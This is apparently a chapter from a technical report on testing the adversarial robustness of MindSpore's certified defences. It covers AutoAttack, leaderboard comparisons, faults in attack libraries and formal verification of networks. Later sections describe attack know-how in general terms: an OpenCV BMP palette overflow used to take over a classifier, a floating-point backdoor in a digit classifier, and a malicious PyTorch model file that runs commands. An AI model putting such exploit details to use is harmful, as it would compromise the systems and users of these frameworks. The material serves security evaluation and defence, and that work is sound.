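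Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and by definition nobody can standardise them. Croce and Hein built a standard test instead. Their AutoAttack runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, with the usual loss function
- Auto-PGD with a new loss function, aimed in turn at up to nine wrong answers
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model
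- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image

Auto-PGD explores the permitted changes with large steps, then refines the result with smaller ones. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget. At set points, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss or if the result has stopped improving.

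The new loss function deals with the rounding problem. For an attack that accepts any wrong answer, it is

−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 6 and the next two score 4 and 2, the loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so large scores alone cannot mask the network's gradients. The choice of loss function can decide the result. One network in Croce and Hein's tests scored 89.48% under Auto-PGD with the usual loss and 0.00% with the new one.

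AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if all four of its attacks fail. It uses up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image, compared with Huawei's five steps.

Croce and Hein tested 49 models from recent papers with AutoAttack, and 48 had a lower robust accuracy than their papers had reported. The score fell by more than ten percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight, in one case from 66.9% to 26.9%. The exception was a model whose original evaluation had already used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, which put it ahead of several newer models that had seemed much better.

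On handwritten digits, however, the black-box Square Attack was the strongest of the four, even though the other three could use the model's gradients. Huawei tested its hardened digit networks only with gradient attacks, so a tester should also run Square Attack or a similar attack.

### Where the 43.55% stands

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and treats adaptive attacks as complementary. Anyone can submit a better attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard shows the lowest known robust accuracy. The table compares some of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 figures at ε = 8/255 with Huawei's.

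| Model | Unaltered images | Under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| Average of 98 robust models | 87.49% | 53.44% | AutoAttack |
| ResNet-50 from the "Robustness library" (2019) | 87.03% | 49.25% | AutoAttack |
| Model of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | AutoAttack |
| MindSpore 1.9, hardened ResNet50 | 83.49% | 43.55% | PGD, 5 steps |

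The average comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. It lists a different model as the most robust, at 75.28%, because it counts only AutoAttack results. An adapted attack has since reduced that model's score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second. AutoAttack has overestimated other defences by more, including one that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but whose best known estimate is 7.40%.

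The highest-ranked model is not a fair target for a toolbox demonstration, because its developers used a very large network and 300 million synthetic training images. The leaderboard may also be behind the state of the art, since Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 model on it newer than 2024 in July 2026.

Huawei's 43.55% is not directly comparable with the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues, because the two figures come from very different attacks. AutoAttack would probably lower Huawei's figure, but nobody has published by how much. Mądry and colleagues' model scored 50.0% under seven PGD steps in the original paper, about six points more than in Croce and Hein's test. In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, a model scored 51.31% under 50 PGD steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a drop of almost nine points. Similar drops would leave Huawei's model at about 38% or 35%, but these are guesses based on other networks.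 An AutoAttack score below the security target's pass mark of 34.84% would not breach the requirement, because the mark applies only to the five-step attack.

Adversarial training with PGD does not usually mask gradients, which supports Huawei's choice of attack. More steps of the same kind of attack should therefore come close to measuring the model's true robustness. On the model of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD with the usual loss gave an accuracy of 44.75%, only 0.7 points above the result for all four attacks. A tester with little time could get a good estimate for Huawei's hardened model by running PGD on it with 100 smaller steps.

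The 2019 ResNet-50 is closer in design to Huawei's model. It kept 49.25% accuracy under a much stronger attack than the one that reduced Huawei's model to 43.55%, so Huawei's model was almost certainly less robust. The most likely reason is that Huawei trained its model for only five epochs, which is enough to show that the defence works but not to make it as effective as it could be.

Huawei's model also lost a fairly large 11.4 points of accuracy on ordinary images. For robust CIFAR-10 models whose exact architecture has a published ordinary result, Bunzel found an average loss of 7.9 points and a maximum of 15.8.

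### The defence with the better score

Huawei's other defence, training on single-step gradient-sign examples, appears stronger. ResNet50 scored 60.41% under the gradient-sign attack after this training. This figure most needs a second test because single-step training can fail completely at this budget.

*Catastrophic Overfitting* reports results for a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10. At a budget of 4/255, plain single-step training gave 61.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, the same method produced a model that classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly but none under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues had also seen this kind of collapse, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Variants of the method that add random noise or limit the change in another way still scored between 35.77% and 42.43%.

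Huawei's single-step model scored 85.62% on unaltered images, close to the collapsed model's accuracy. But a model that had not collapsed could score the same, and Huawei used a different network and training schedule. MindArmour already includes the PGD attack that would show whether Huawei's model had collapsed too, and the test would take little extra time. Until someone runs it, application developers should not assume that the defence with the higher published score is better.

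### Faults in the testing tools

A stronger attack improves a robustness test only if its code works correctly. Pintor and colleagues found a flaw in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). All four returned the image from the last step, even if an earlier image had fooled the model and the last one did not, so they counted some successful attacks as failures. Keeping the best image found during the attack fixes this.

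They also proposed six automatic warning signs, which they call indicators of attack failure:

| Warning sign | What the tester sees |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it |
| Unstable predictions | The loss jumps when the image changes very slightly |
| Silent success | An earlier image fooled the model, but the final one does not |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving when the attack stops |
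| Transfer failure | The images fool a stand-in model but not the real one |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change |

Pintor and colleagues check for incomplete optimisation by testing whether the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. Huawei's PGD attack stopped after five steps, so it would have to run longer for this check to be used.

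The last sign applies to a result already in the security target. Huawei's Carlini-Wagner attack has no stated limit, yet it left 64.38% of the photographs correctly classified. Pintor and colleagues' reasoning implies that this is evidence that the attack failed, and that a tester should fix it before using its score.

They tested the warning signs on defences that other researchers had shown to be weak, using 100 test images for each. Repairing the attack reduced the accuracy of defensive distillation, which trains a network to give extremely confident answers, from 95% to 1%. The accuracy of a network with deliberately erratic gradients fell from 67% to 9%. The standard error with 100 images can reach five percentage points, but both drops are far larger. None of the signs appeared on an adversarially trained model that scored 48% under 100 PGD steps. They warn that the absence of signs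 does not prove robustness, because a better attack may still exist.

Libraries also differ in how well they carry out the same attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original authors' code. It tested the implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and then, without some of the weaker implementations, on four models for the larger ImageNet photographs. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute an answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient.

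To rank the attacks, they plotted the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget. The faster an attack pushes accuracy down, the smaller the area under its curve. They built a best-case curve by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found. An attack's "optimality" is

(ρε₀ − its area) / (ρε₀ − best-case area)

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the budget at which the best-case curve reaches zero. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, so that ρε₀ is 9. If the best-case area is 3 and an attack's area is 4.5, its optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. An attack that matched the best case on every image would score 100%.

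On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the change to each pixel, the original Auto-PGD code scored 97.5% and ART's version 77.5%. With a limit on the sum of all the changes instead, the original scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which summarises the work, quotes only the larger gap and does not mention the type of limit. Huawei's tests limit the change to each pixel, so the smaller gap is the relevant one.

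Neither gap proves that ART's code was wrong. The main difference was that ART started the attack from five random points by default and the original from one, so ART used up its allowance of passes sooner. Without that limit, the gap might be smaller. The original code can also do worse than other versions. On ImageNet, with a limit per pixel, it scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%, apparently because the two used different loss functions. The gradient-sign attack performed about equally in five libraries, since it takes a single step, which leaves little room for variation.

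Cinà and colleagues did not include MindArmour, so its attacks have no optimality score. A tester could check them on a public model from RobustBench whose robust accuracy is already known. If MindArmour's PGD left the 2019 ResNet-50 with 70% robust accuracy, the tester would know the attack was too weak to trust on a new model. The same caution applies to the adversarial examples from other frameworks that the laboratory used in its penetration test.

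### Moving a model between frameworks and devices

AutoAttack's code was written mainly for PyTorch, so to use it on a MindSpore model, a tester must either connect the two frameworks or copy the model's parameters into PyTorch. Copying can change the model's behaviour.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment*, used a conversion tool to copy networks from TensorFlow to three other frameworks. Most of the networks kept their accuracy, but a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 fell from 82.66% to 74.35% in Microsoft's CNTK. The outputs of the first layers differed only around the seventh decimal place, but the gap grew from layer to layer until the two versions gave different answers. The same network lost 5.6 points in a web browser. Guo and colleagues investigated that drop and found a bug, which the software's developers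 confirmed.

A drop of eight points would ruin a robustness test, because the tester would be attacking a different model. Before any attack, the tester should run the same unaltered images through both versions and compare the raw scores as well as the final answers.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the choice of framework affects robustness. They trained four image networks in each of TensorFlow, PyTorch, CNTK and MXNet with identical settings, training each network five times per framework and keeping the model with the highest validation accuracy. They picked 1,000 images that all the models classified correctly and ran three attacks on them, ten times each: the gradient-sign attack, an attack on single pixels, and the Boundary Attack, which starts with a large change to the image and shrinks it.

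Models from CNTK generally resisted the attacks best, and those from PyTorch and MXNet tended to be the most vulnerable. The evidence that the frameworks caused this is weak because there was only one model per network and framework. A difference could therefore come from chance in training, which repeating the attack ten times does not rule out. The Boundary Attack fooled every model on every image, so it does not show which were more robust. For the other two attacks, the ranking gives 0 to the framework whose model was fooled least often and 1 to the one whose model was fooled most often, however large or small the gap.

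To test the frameworks properly, researchers would have to train many models in each and check whether results differ more between frameworks than between runs of the same framework. The 2019 versions are also long out of date, and MindSpore was not yet open source at the time. Application developers have no reason to choose a framework based on these results.

Developers often shrink a model for small devices by quantisation, which stores its parameters with fewer bits. Guo and colleagues found that reducing a digit-recognition network from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers on Android phones left its accuracy on the standard test images at 99.13%. On a second set of images that they had generated, its accuracy fell from 89.24% to 83.31%. These tests did not measure robust accuracy, but they are a good reason to attack the version of the model that will run in the product, on the device that will run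 it.

### Automated testing

A re-test involves many runs, and a small change in the settings can alter the result. NIST commissioned Dioptra, an open-source platform that helps organise these runs. According to Flaherty, in *Open source tool tackles untrustworthy AI*, users can design, run and track experiments through a web page or from their own programs. The aim is to find out which attacks make a model perform worse, and by how much, so that companies can check AI developers' claims about their systems.

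Flaherty describes Dioptra as a tool for assessing AI frameworks, but the attacks act on models, so a tester would first have to train a model with MindSpore. Dioptra would be most useful for recording the details Huawei left out, such as the number of images and the random seed, so the next tester could repeat the experiment exactly.

Other researchers have tried to automate the choice of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's fixed set of four attacks with an automatically assembled combination. *Auto-ART* (2026) adds checks before the main test for signs of a misleading result, such as a large gap between white-box and black-box scores. Its developers tried it on ten RobustBench models with published robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69%. By default, it runs PGD for 100 steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255.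 That is twenty times as many steps as in Huawei's test, with each step half the size.

Such tools reduce the work of repeating known attacks and help testers notice known mistakes. They help less when a defence works in an unfamiliar way, because someone still has to study it and design an attack for it. MindSpore's two defences are both standard forms of adversarial training, so existing tools should be enough to test them.

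## Mathematical proofs of robustness

Attacks give only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, while a mathematical proof gives a lower limit because it covers every change within the budget, including those nobody has tried.

### A bound worked by hand

Consider a classifier with two inputs, a and b, and the margin

m = 2a − b − 0.5

Suppose a classifier with inputs a and b has the margin m = 2a − b − 0.5, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of its rival. The classifier's answer is right as long as m is positive. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the margin is 0.5. An attacker who may change each input by up to ε does the most damage by lowering a and raising b by ε, which reduces the margin by 2ε + ε = 3ε. With ε = 0.1, the margin stays at 0.2 or more, which proves the classifier robust for this input and this ε. With ε = 0.2, the attacker can lower the margin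 to −0.1 by changing the inputs to a = 0.4 and b = 0.4.

### How bounds pass through layers

A verifier is a program that looks for proofs that real networks are robust. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range and calculates each layer's ranges from those of the previous layer.

Suppose a network computes the same margin in two layers. The first computes u = 4a and v = 2a + b, then applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. The second computes m = u − v − 0.5. With ε = 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, so u lies between 2.0 and 2.8 and v between 1.1 and 1.7. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 2.0 − 1.7 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the proof fails even though the true minimum is still 0.2.

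The bound is loose because it combines the smallest u, which requires a = 0.5, with the largest v, which requires a = 0.7, and no single input produces both. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this the dependency problem. In a deep network, the bounds can become looser from layer to layer.

Better verifiers carry formulas forward instead of ranges. Here 4a − (2a + b) − 0.5 simplifies to 2a − b − 0.5, which gives the correct minimum of 0.2. ReLU makes this harder when a unit's input could be either negative or positive, because the unit's output then has a kink. The verifier encloses the kink between straight lines, which loosens the bound again. If the bound is too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit off and one with it on, and bounds each separately. Fifty undecided units could in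 the worst case require 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion, so verifiers often run out of time.

Developers can train a network to keep its bounds tight, but this lowers its accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a CIFAR-10 network trained this way for a perturbation budget of 8/255. It classified 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier proved 35.49% both correct and robust. Another 1.34% remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each, so the network's robust accuracy lies between 35.5% and 36.8%. Nobody has published a lower limit for Huawei's hardened ResNet50, which scored 43.55% under attack at the same budget. At the smaller budget of 2/255, a network trained for provability classified 83.54% of unaltered images correctly, and 66.04% were proved both correct and robust.

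### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on larger networks than bound propagation does, because it uses only the network's predictions and doesn't have to follow every layer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn any classifier that performs well under random noise into a new classifier with a proven radius. For each image, the new classifier returns the class that the original predicts most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel.

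Let pA be a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and pB an upper limit on the probability of any other. The new classifier's answer then stays the same for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

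The formula works because shifting an image by a distance r shifts its cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when r is small compared with σ. In the worst case, the top answer's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), while the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). In the example, both probabilities reach 0.5 when r is 0.64.

R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it is not comparable with a limit on the change to each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives a distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. If every number changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of just under 3/255.

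The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network. A program runs the network on a sample of noisy copies and calculates a lower bound for pA at a chosen confidence level. Suppose the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 copies and the developer wants 99.9% confidence. The true pA could still be as low as 0.9931, because the chance of that result would then be 0.9931 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.001. With σ = 0.5 and pB = 1 − pA, the radius is 1.23. Getting the same answer for all of 100,000 copies would raise it to about 1.9. In either case, the chance of overstating the radius is at most one in a thousand.

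Cohen and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet photographs that was correct and provably robust on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, when no other method of proof worked on that dataset. The proof applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a traffic-sign developer would have to run the network many times on every camera image, which may be too slow for a car.

### What verifiers can solve

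The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on the same tasks. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or find a counterexample. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026. The regular track had 3,373 tasks in 24 groups. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 groups for the previous year's competition.

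The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the tasks (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the groups.

| Task group | Parameters | Tasks | Proven | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
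| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how difficult its tasks are. Some tasks for the 138-million-parameter network allow changes to only a single pixel, while the small transformers contain operations that are hard to bound. The people who proposed the tasks chose which ones to include, so the 94% does not show what share of images a developer could expect to prove robust. For the CIFAR-100 networks, for instance, they removed images that simple bound propagation could settle.

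The traffic-sign tasks are closest to the application developer's problem. They use three networks with mostly one-bit parameters, three images per network and five perturbation budgets from 1 to 15, apparently on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. No tool proved robustness in any case. This is weak evidence about traffic-sign classifiers in general, because the networks are unusual and the description mentions no adversarial training, but developers may find that a verifier cannot prove anything about an ordinary classifier.

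Finding counterexamples is much easier than finding proofs. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs a PGD attack and then bound propagation without splitting into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools incurred at least one penalty for a wrong answer, which loses 150 points, while a correct answer earns 10. Some penalties were for missing or invalid counterexamples, which are easy to detect. A false proof is harder to catch, because someone has to find a counterexample that the tool missed. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, of which α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The proposers had already removed images for which they could find an adversarial example, so nobody could easily refute the other 77, and it is unclear whether ACT is better on these networks or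 wrong.

Vibecheck came second in the competition, with 3,108 tasks settled and no penalties. An AI coding tool did most of the work of building it, under the direction of two researchers over two months. The competition result is encouraging test evidence, but it does not prove that the verifier is correct.

### Proofs and floating-point arithmetic

Most verifiers prove statements about real numbers, but frameworks compute in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. PyTorch and TensorFlow normally use 32 bits. In that format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The result depends on the order of the additions, which the framework and the hardware determine. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used rounding errors to refute the results of two verifiers.

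Szász and colleagues hid sums of this kind in a digit classifier, so that the order of the additions or the numerical precision switched on a backdoor. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one such network classified 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten, but 0.11% when it received them one at a time. The pattern was reversed in Flux, another framework, on an ordinary processor. All eight verifiers they tested wrongly passed images on a network designed to fail at a different precision from the verifier's own. The parameters were identical in every setting, so a proof about the parameters alone could not have covered every setting.

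These networks were malicious, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examined ordinary ones. The verifier it used relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. In the two-input example, this limit is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, so the margin of 0.5 proves robustness up to a Euclidean distance of 0.5/2.24, or about 0.22. The verifier's code had a formal proof of correctness, but that proof assumed that the network computes with real numbers.

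Murray found false proofs for ordinary models only at budgets between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual budgets, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none. Murray then altered a CIFAR-10 model by adding four million to the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect afterwards. The model lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the rounding errors became large, and 370 of its proofs (7.9%) were false. Rounding is therefore a more serious concern for developers who download a model from a stranger than for those who train their own.

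A verifier can allow for rounding, but it then proves less. With Murray's allowance, the share of images proven both correct and robust fell from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the actual errors with a 64-bit run raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. Developers often use fewer bits to make models faster, but the method proved nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray's theory also does not cover specialised hardware or operations that a framework merges for speed.

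One could instead verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 such tasks, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

### From the verifier to the framework

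Developers mostly have to get these methods from outside the frameworks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes two metrics for proven robustness, but MindArmour's documentation apparently describes no proof method. PyTorch users have the widest choice. ACT and n2v run on PyTorch, as does auto_LiRPA, the bound propagation library that α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple rely on. Two other entrants, Bright and Agate, use JAX, while CORA and NNV require MATLAB.

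The competition's tools read networks in ONNX, a common exchange format, so a MindSpore user could try exporting a model to it. Any proof would then apply to the exported copy. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, warn that the copy may treat image borders or data layout differently from the original, in which case the proof does not cover the original. Their system avoids this by defining, running and verifying a network in Lean, a language in which a small program checks the proofs. The proof does not cover the code for graphics processors.

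A robustness proof for a traffic-sign classifier would not certify the framework used to train it, because the same framework can also train networks that fail completely. To certify the framework by proof, a provider would need to prove a statement that holds for every network its customers might build.

One candidate for proof is the correctness of gradients. George and colleagues proved that, in exact arithmetic, their system computes the true derivative of any well-formed network built from the operations it supports. A theorem like this would rule out a reversed sign in the gradient calculation for every model, whereas the laboratory's tests of MindSpore could catch that error only in the networks tested.

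Another claim is that the provider's verifier is sound, meaning that whenever it reports a proof, no permitted change alters the answer. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls proving this directly close to infeasible for a mature verifier, because the software is so complex. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains the alternative, in which the verifier writes out its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. The provider then has to prove only the checker correct, because a correct checker will reject any faulty proof caused by an error in the verifier.

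This approach does not yet work for networks as large as those in VNN-COMP. According to *PICID* (2025), only one checker for neural networks had been formally verified, and it could handle only small networks. The proofs are also very large, although *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports average size reductions of 37% to 82%. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every entrant.

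A Common Criteria security target could include the soundness of a verifier as a functional requirement. The requirement would have to name the supported operations and the arithmetic, but unlike those that Huawei wrote for MindSpore, it would not need a dataset, reference network or pass mark. The developer would still have to run the certified verifier on the finished classifier, and it might fail to prove the classifier robust.

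## Whether the certificate's assumptions hold: software flaws and developer surveys

The MindSpore certificate assumes that the computers are securely configured, that the training data is trustworthy, and that the application developer chooses suitable defences and checks the format of incoming data. The laboratory did not test these assumptions, but records of software flaws and surveys of practitioners give some idea of how often they hold. Flaws are common in frameworks and in the libraries they depend on, and many projects allow vulnerable versions long after a fix is available. Most surveys find that practitioners know little about attacks on models.

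### Images that take over a computer

An attacker who can send files to an application may be able to exploit a software flaw instead of using an adversarial example. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) tested Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch and found dozens of flaws. Fifteen have entries in the CVE list, a public register of known software flaws. All 15 were in libraries that the frameworks or their sample applications used, and 11 were in OpenCV, which reads and processes images.

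One of the OpenCV flaws involved BMP images, which can contain a palette of colours. OpenCV set aside 1,024 bytes for the palette, enough for 256 colours. It then copied as many colours as the file specified without checking the number, so a file that specified more than 256 could make it overwrite neighbouring memory. Xiao and colleagues used such a file to take over a sample image classifier supplied with Caffe and open a remote command line on the machine running it.

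Researchers also found flaws that could let a crafted file overwrite the classifier's answer in memory. This would be an evasion attack with no perturbation budget, and adversarial training would not stop it.

Checking the format of incoming data helps only if the check happens before the flawed code runs. A developer who opens each file with OpenCV to confirm that it is a small colour image has already run the decoder. It would be safer to read the width, height and number of colours from the start of each file with separate code, or to decode the file in a sandbox.

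A traffic-sign classifier that takes images only from a camera in the same car is less exposed, because strangers cannot easily send it files. But if the camera sends its images to a server, an attacker could work out the protocol and send crafted files directly.

Flaws still occur in software that the certified MindSpore packages need, such as the image library Pillow. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python's Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026), Pillow 13.0.0 fixed several flaws in reading EPS, JPEG and TIFF files, some of which let a crafted image run commands. The certified packages also need Python 3.7, which Pillow's maintainers stopped supporting in 2023, so a developer using them cannot simply install the corrected release.

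### Counting framework flaws

In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2022) searched the change histories of TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn, pandas and NumPy for security-related words, read the results by hand and counted 596 flaws. The most common type, with 135 cases, was integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. They also planted faults of the kinds they had found into part of TensorFlow, and the project's own tests missed more than a thousand of them.

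In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024), Lai, Chen and colleagues applied a similar method to five frameworks and libraries and counted 3,049 flaws in data up to January 2023.

| Software | Lines of C, C++ and Python | Flaws counted | Flaws per 100,000 lines | Official CVE records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2.95 million | 2,154 | 73 | 407 |
| OpenCV | 1.41 million | 563 | 40 | 35 |
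| PyTorch | 1.99 million | 217 | 11 | 1 |
| Caffe | 67,000 | 70 | 105 | 0 |
| Keras | 194,000 | 45 | 23 | 0 |

The most common types of flaw were failures to check a function's inputs. Improper validation of an algorithm's parameters made up 9.65% of the flaws, and failure to check the number of dimensions of a tensor (an array of numbers) made up another 8.34%. For example, a function that expects a table but gets a list may read memory that it should not. Failure to release memory after use accounted for 5.48%.

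These counts do not show that PyTorch was ten times as safe as TensorFlow. TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that published security advisories, and Lai and colleagues tuned their search terms on them, so the search was probably best at finding flaws described in TensorFlow's vocabulary. The terms also included words such as "crash" and "overflow", which programmers use for ordinary bugs. One of the paper's examples is a Keras layer that could divide by zero, a fault that is unlikely to help an attacker.

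The two studies also report very different totals for the frameworks they both cover. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues counted 250 flaws in TensorFlow and 75 in PyTorch up to September 2021. With only sixteen more months of data, Lai and colleagues found nearly nine times as many in TensorFlow and nearly three times as many in PyTorch. New flaws can explain some of the increase, but much of it must come from differences in how the researchers searched and what they counted. The types of flaw are more informative than the totals, since both studies found mainly mistakes in handling numbers, memory and unexpected inputs.

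### Records from 2025 and 2026

New testing tools keep finding flaws in mature frameworks. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) describes a tool that tries unusual settings for individual operations on graphics processors. The tool found 13 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, most of which corrupted memory without producing an error message.

Another tool, described in *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025), found a flaw in TensorFlow that allows denial of service and one in PyTorch that produces wrong results. The PyTorch flaw was in a compiler that merges several operations into one for speed. The compiler treated a value as always positive when it could be zero, so the compiled model could give a different output from the original. PyTorch's maintainers treated the bug as urgent and fixed it, and it has a CVE number. A flaw like this can undermine a robustness test if a developer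 runs the attacks on the original model and then ships the compiled one.

MindSpore has very few public vulnerability records. CVELogic's automatically compiled *mindspore CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (9)* showed nine in June 2026. These are probably the eight in MindSpore's own 2021 advisories, plus one from 2023. Safety CLI rates several of the 2021 flaws at 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

If so, the list omits two more recent flaws. *CVE-2025-3144* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes memory corruption in a mathematical function of MindSpore 2.5.0. It rates the flaw at 4.8 because an attacker must already have access to the machine. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-3145* (2025) describes a similar flaw in a neighbouring function. Working attacks on both were public.

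A low count of disclosed flaws could mean that MindSpore's code is good, or that few outsiders have looked for flaws in it. The count is also incomplete, because MindSpore's disclosure policy is not to confirm or discuss a flaw until the project has resolved and announced it.

The vulnerability count for MindArmour, the toolbox containing the certified functions, is even less informative. At the end of 2024, Safety listed no known vulnerabilities in any version, but vulnerability databases rarely record bugs like those Huawei had fixed in several of MindArmour's attacks for the two evaluations.

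### A model file that runs commands

PyTorch's unsafe loading of model files is one ordinary software flaw that makes robust accuracy irrelevant. In the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could run commands even with `weights_only`, the setting the maintainers recommended. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected.

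Suppose the traffic-sign developer had used PyTorch and started from a pre-trained network downloaded from a stranger. Even with the recommended setting turned on, loading the file would run commands that an attacker had hidden in it, with the same privileges as the developer's program. Those commands could install a small program that changes the classifier's answer to "speed limit 100" whenever it recognises a stop sign.

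The attacker replaces the answer after the network has calculated it, so the network itself could remain intact, and no form of adversarial training would help. If someone tested the network's parameters on another computer, it might well keep 70% robust accuracy under a strong attack, and a proof of robustness for those parameters would still be valid.

The maintainers corrected this flaw in version 2.6.0, released before the public record appeared in April 2025. A second flaw in the setting let a malicious file corrupt memory, according to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), and version 2.10.0 fixes it. In June 2026, the Linux distribution Debian's tracking page for the second flaw, *CVE-2026-24747*, still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable, including version 2.6.0, which had corrected the first flaw.

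Developers also have to use the protection. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Flash_attn package* reports that training code in flash-attention, a package for speeding up language models, loads checkpoints without turning the setting on. PyTorch has turned it on by default since version 2.6, so the omission mainly affects people using older versions.

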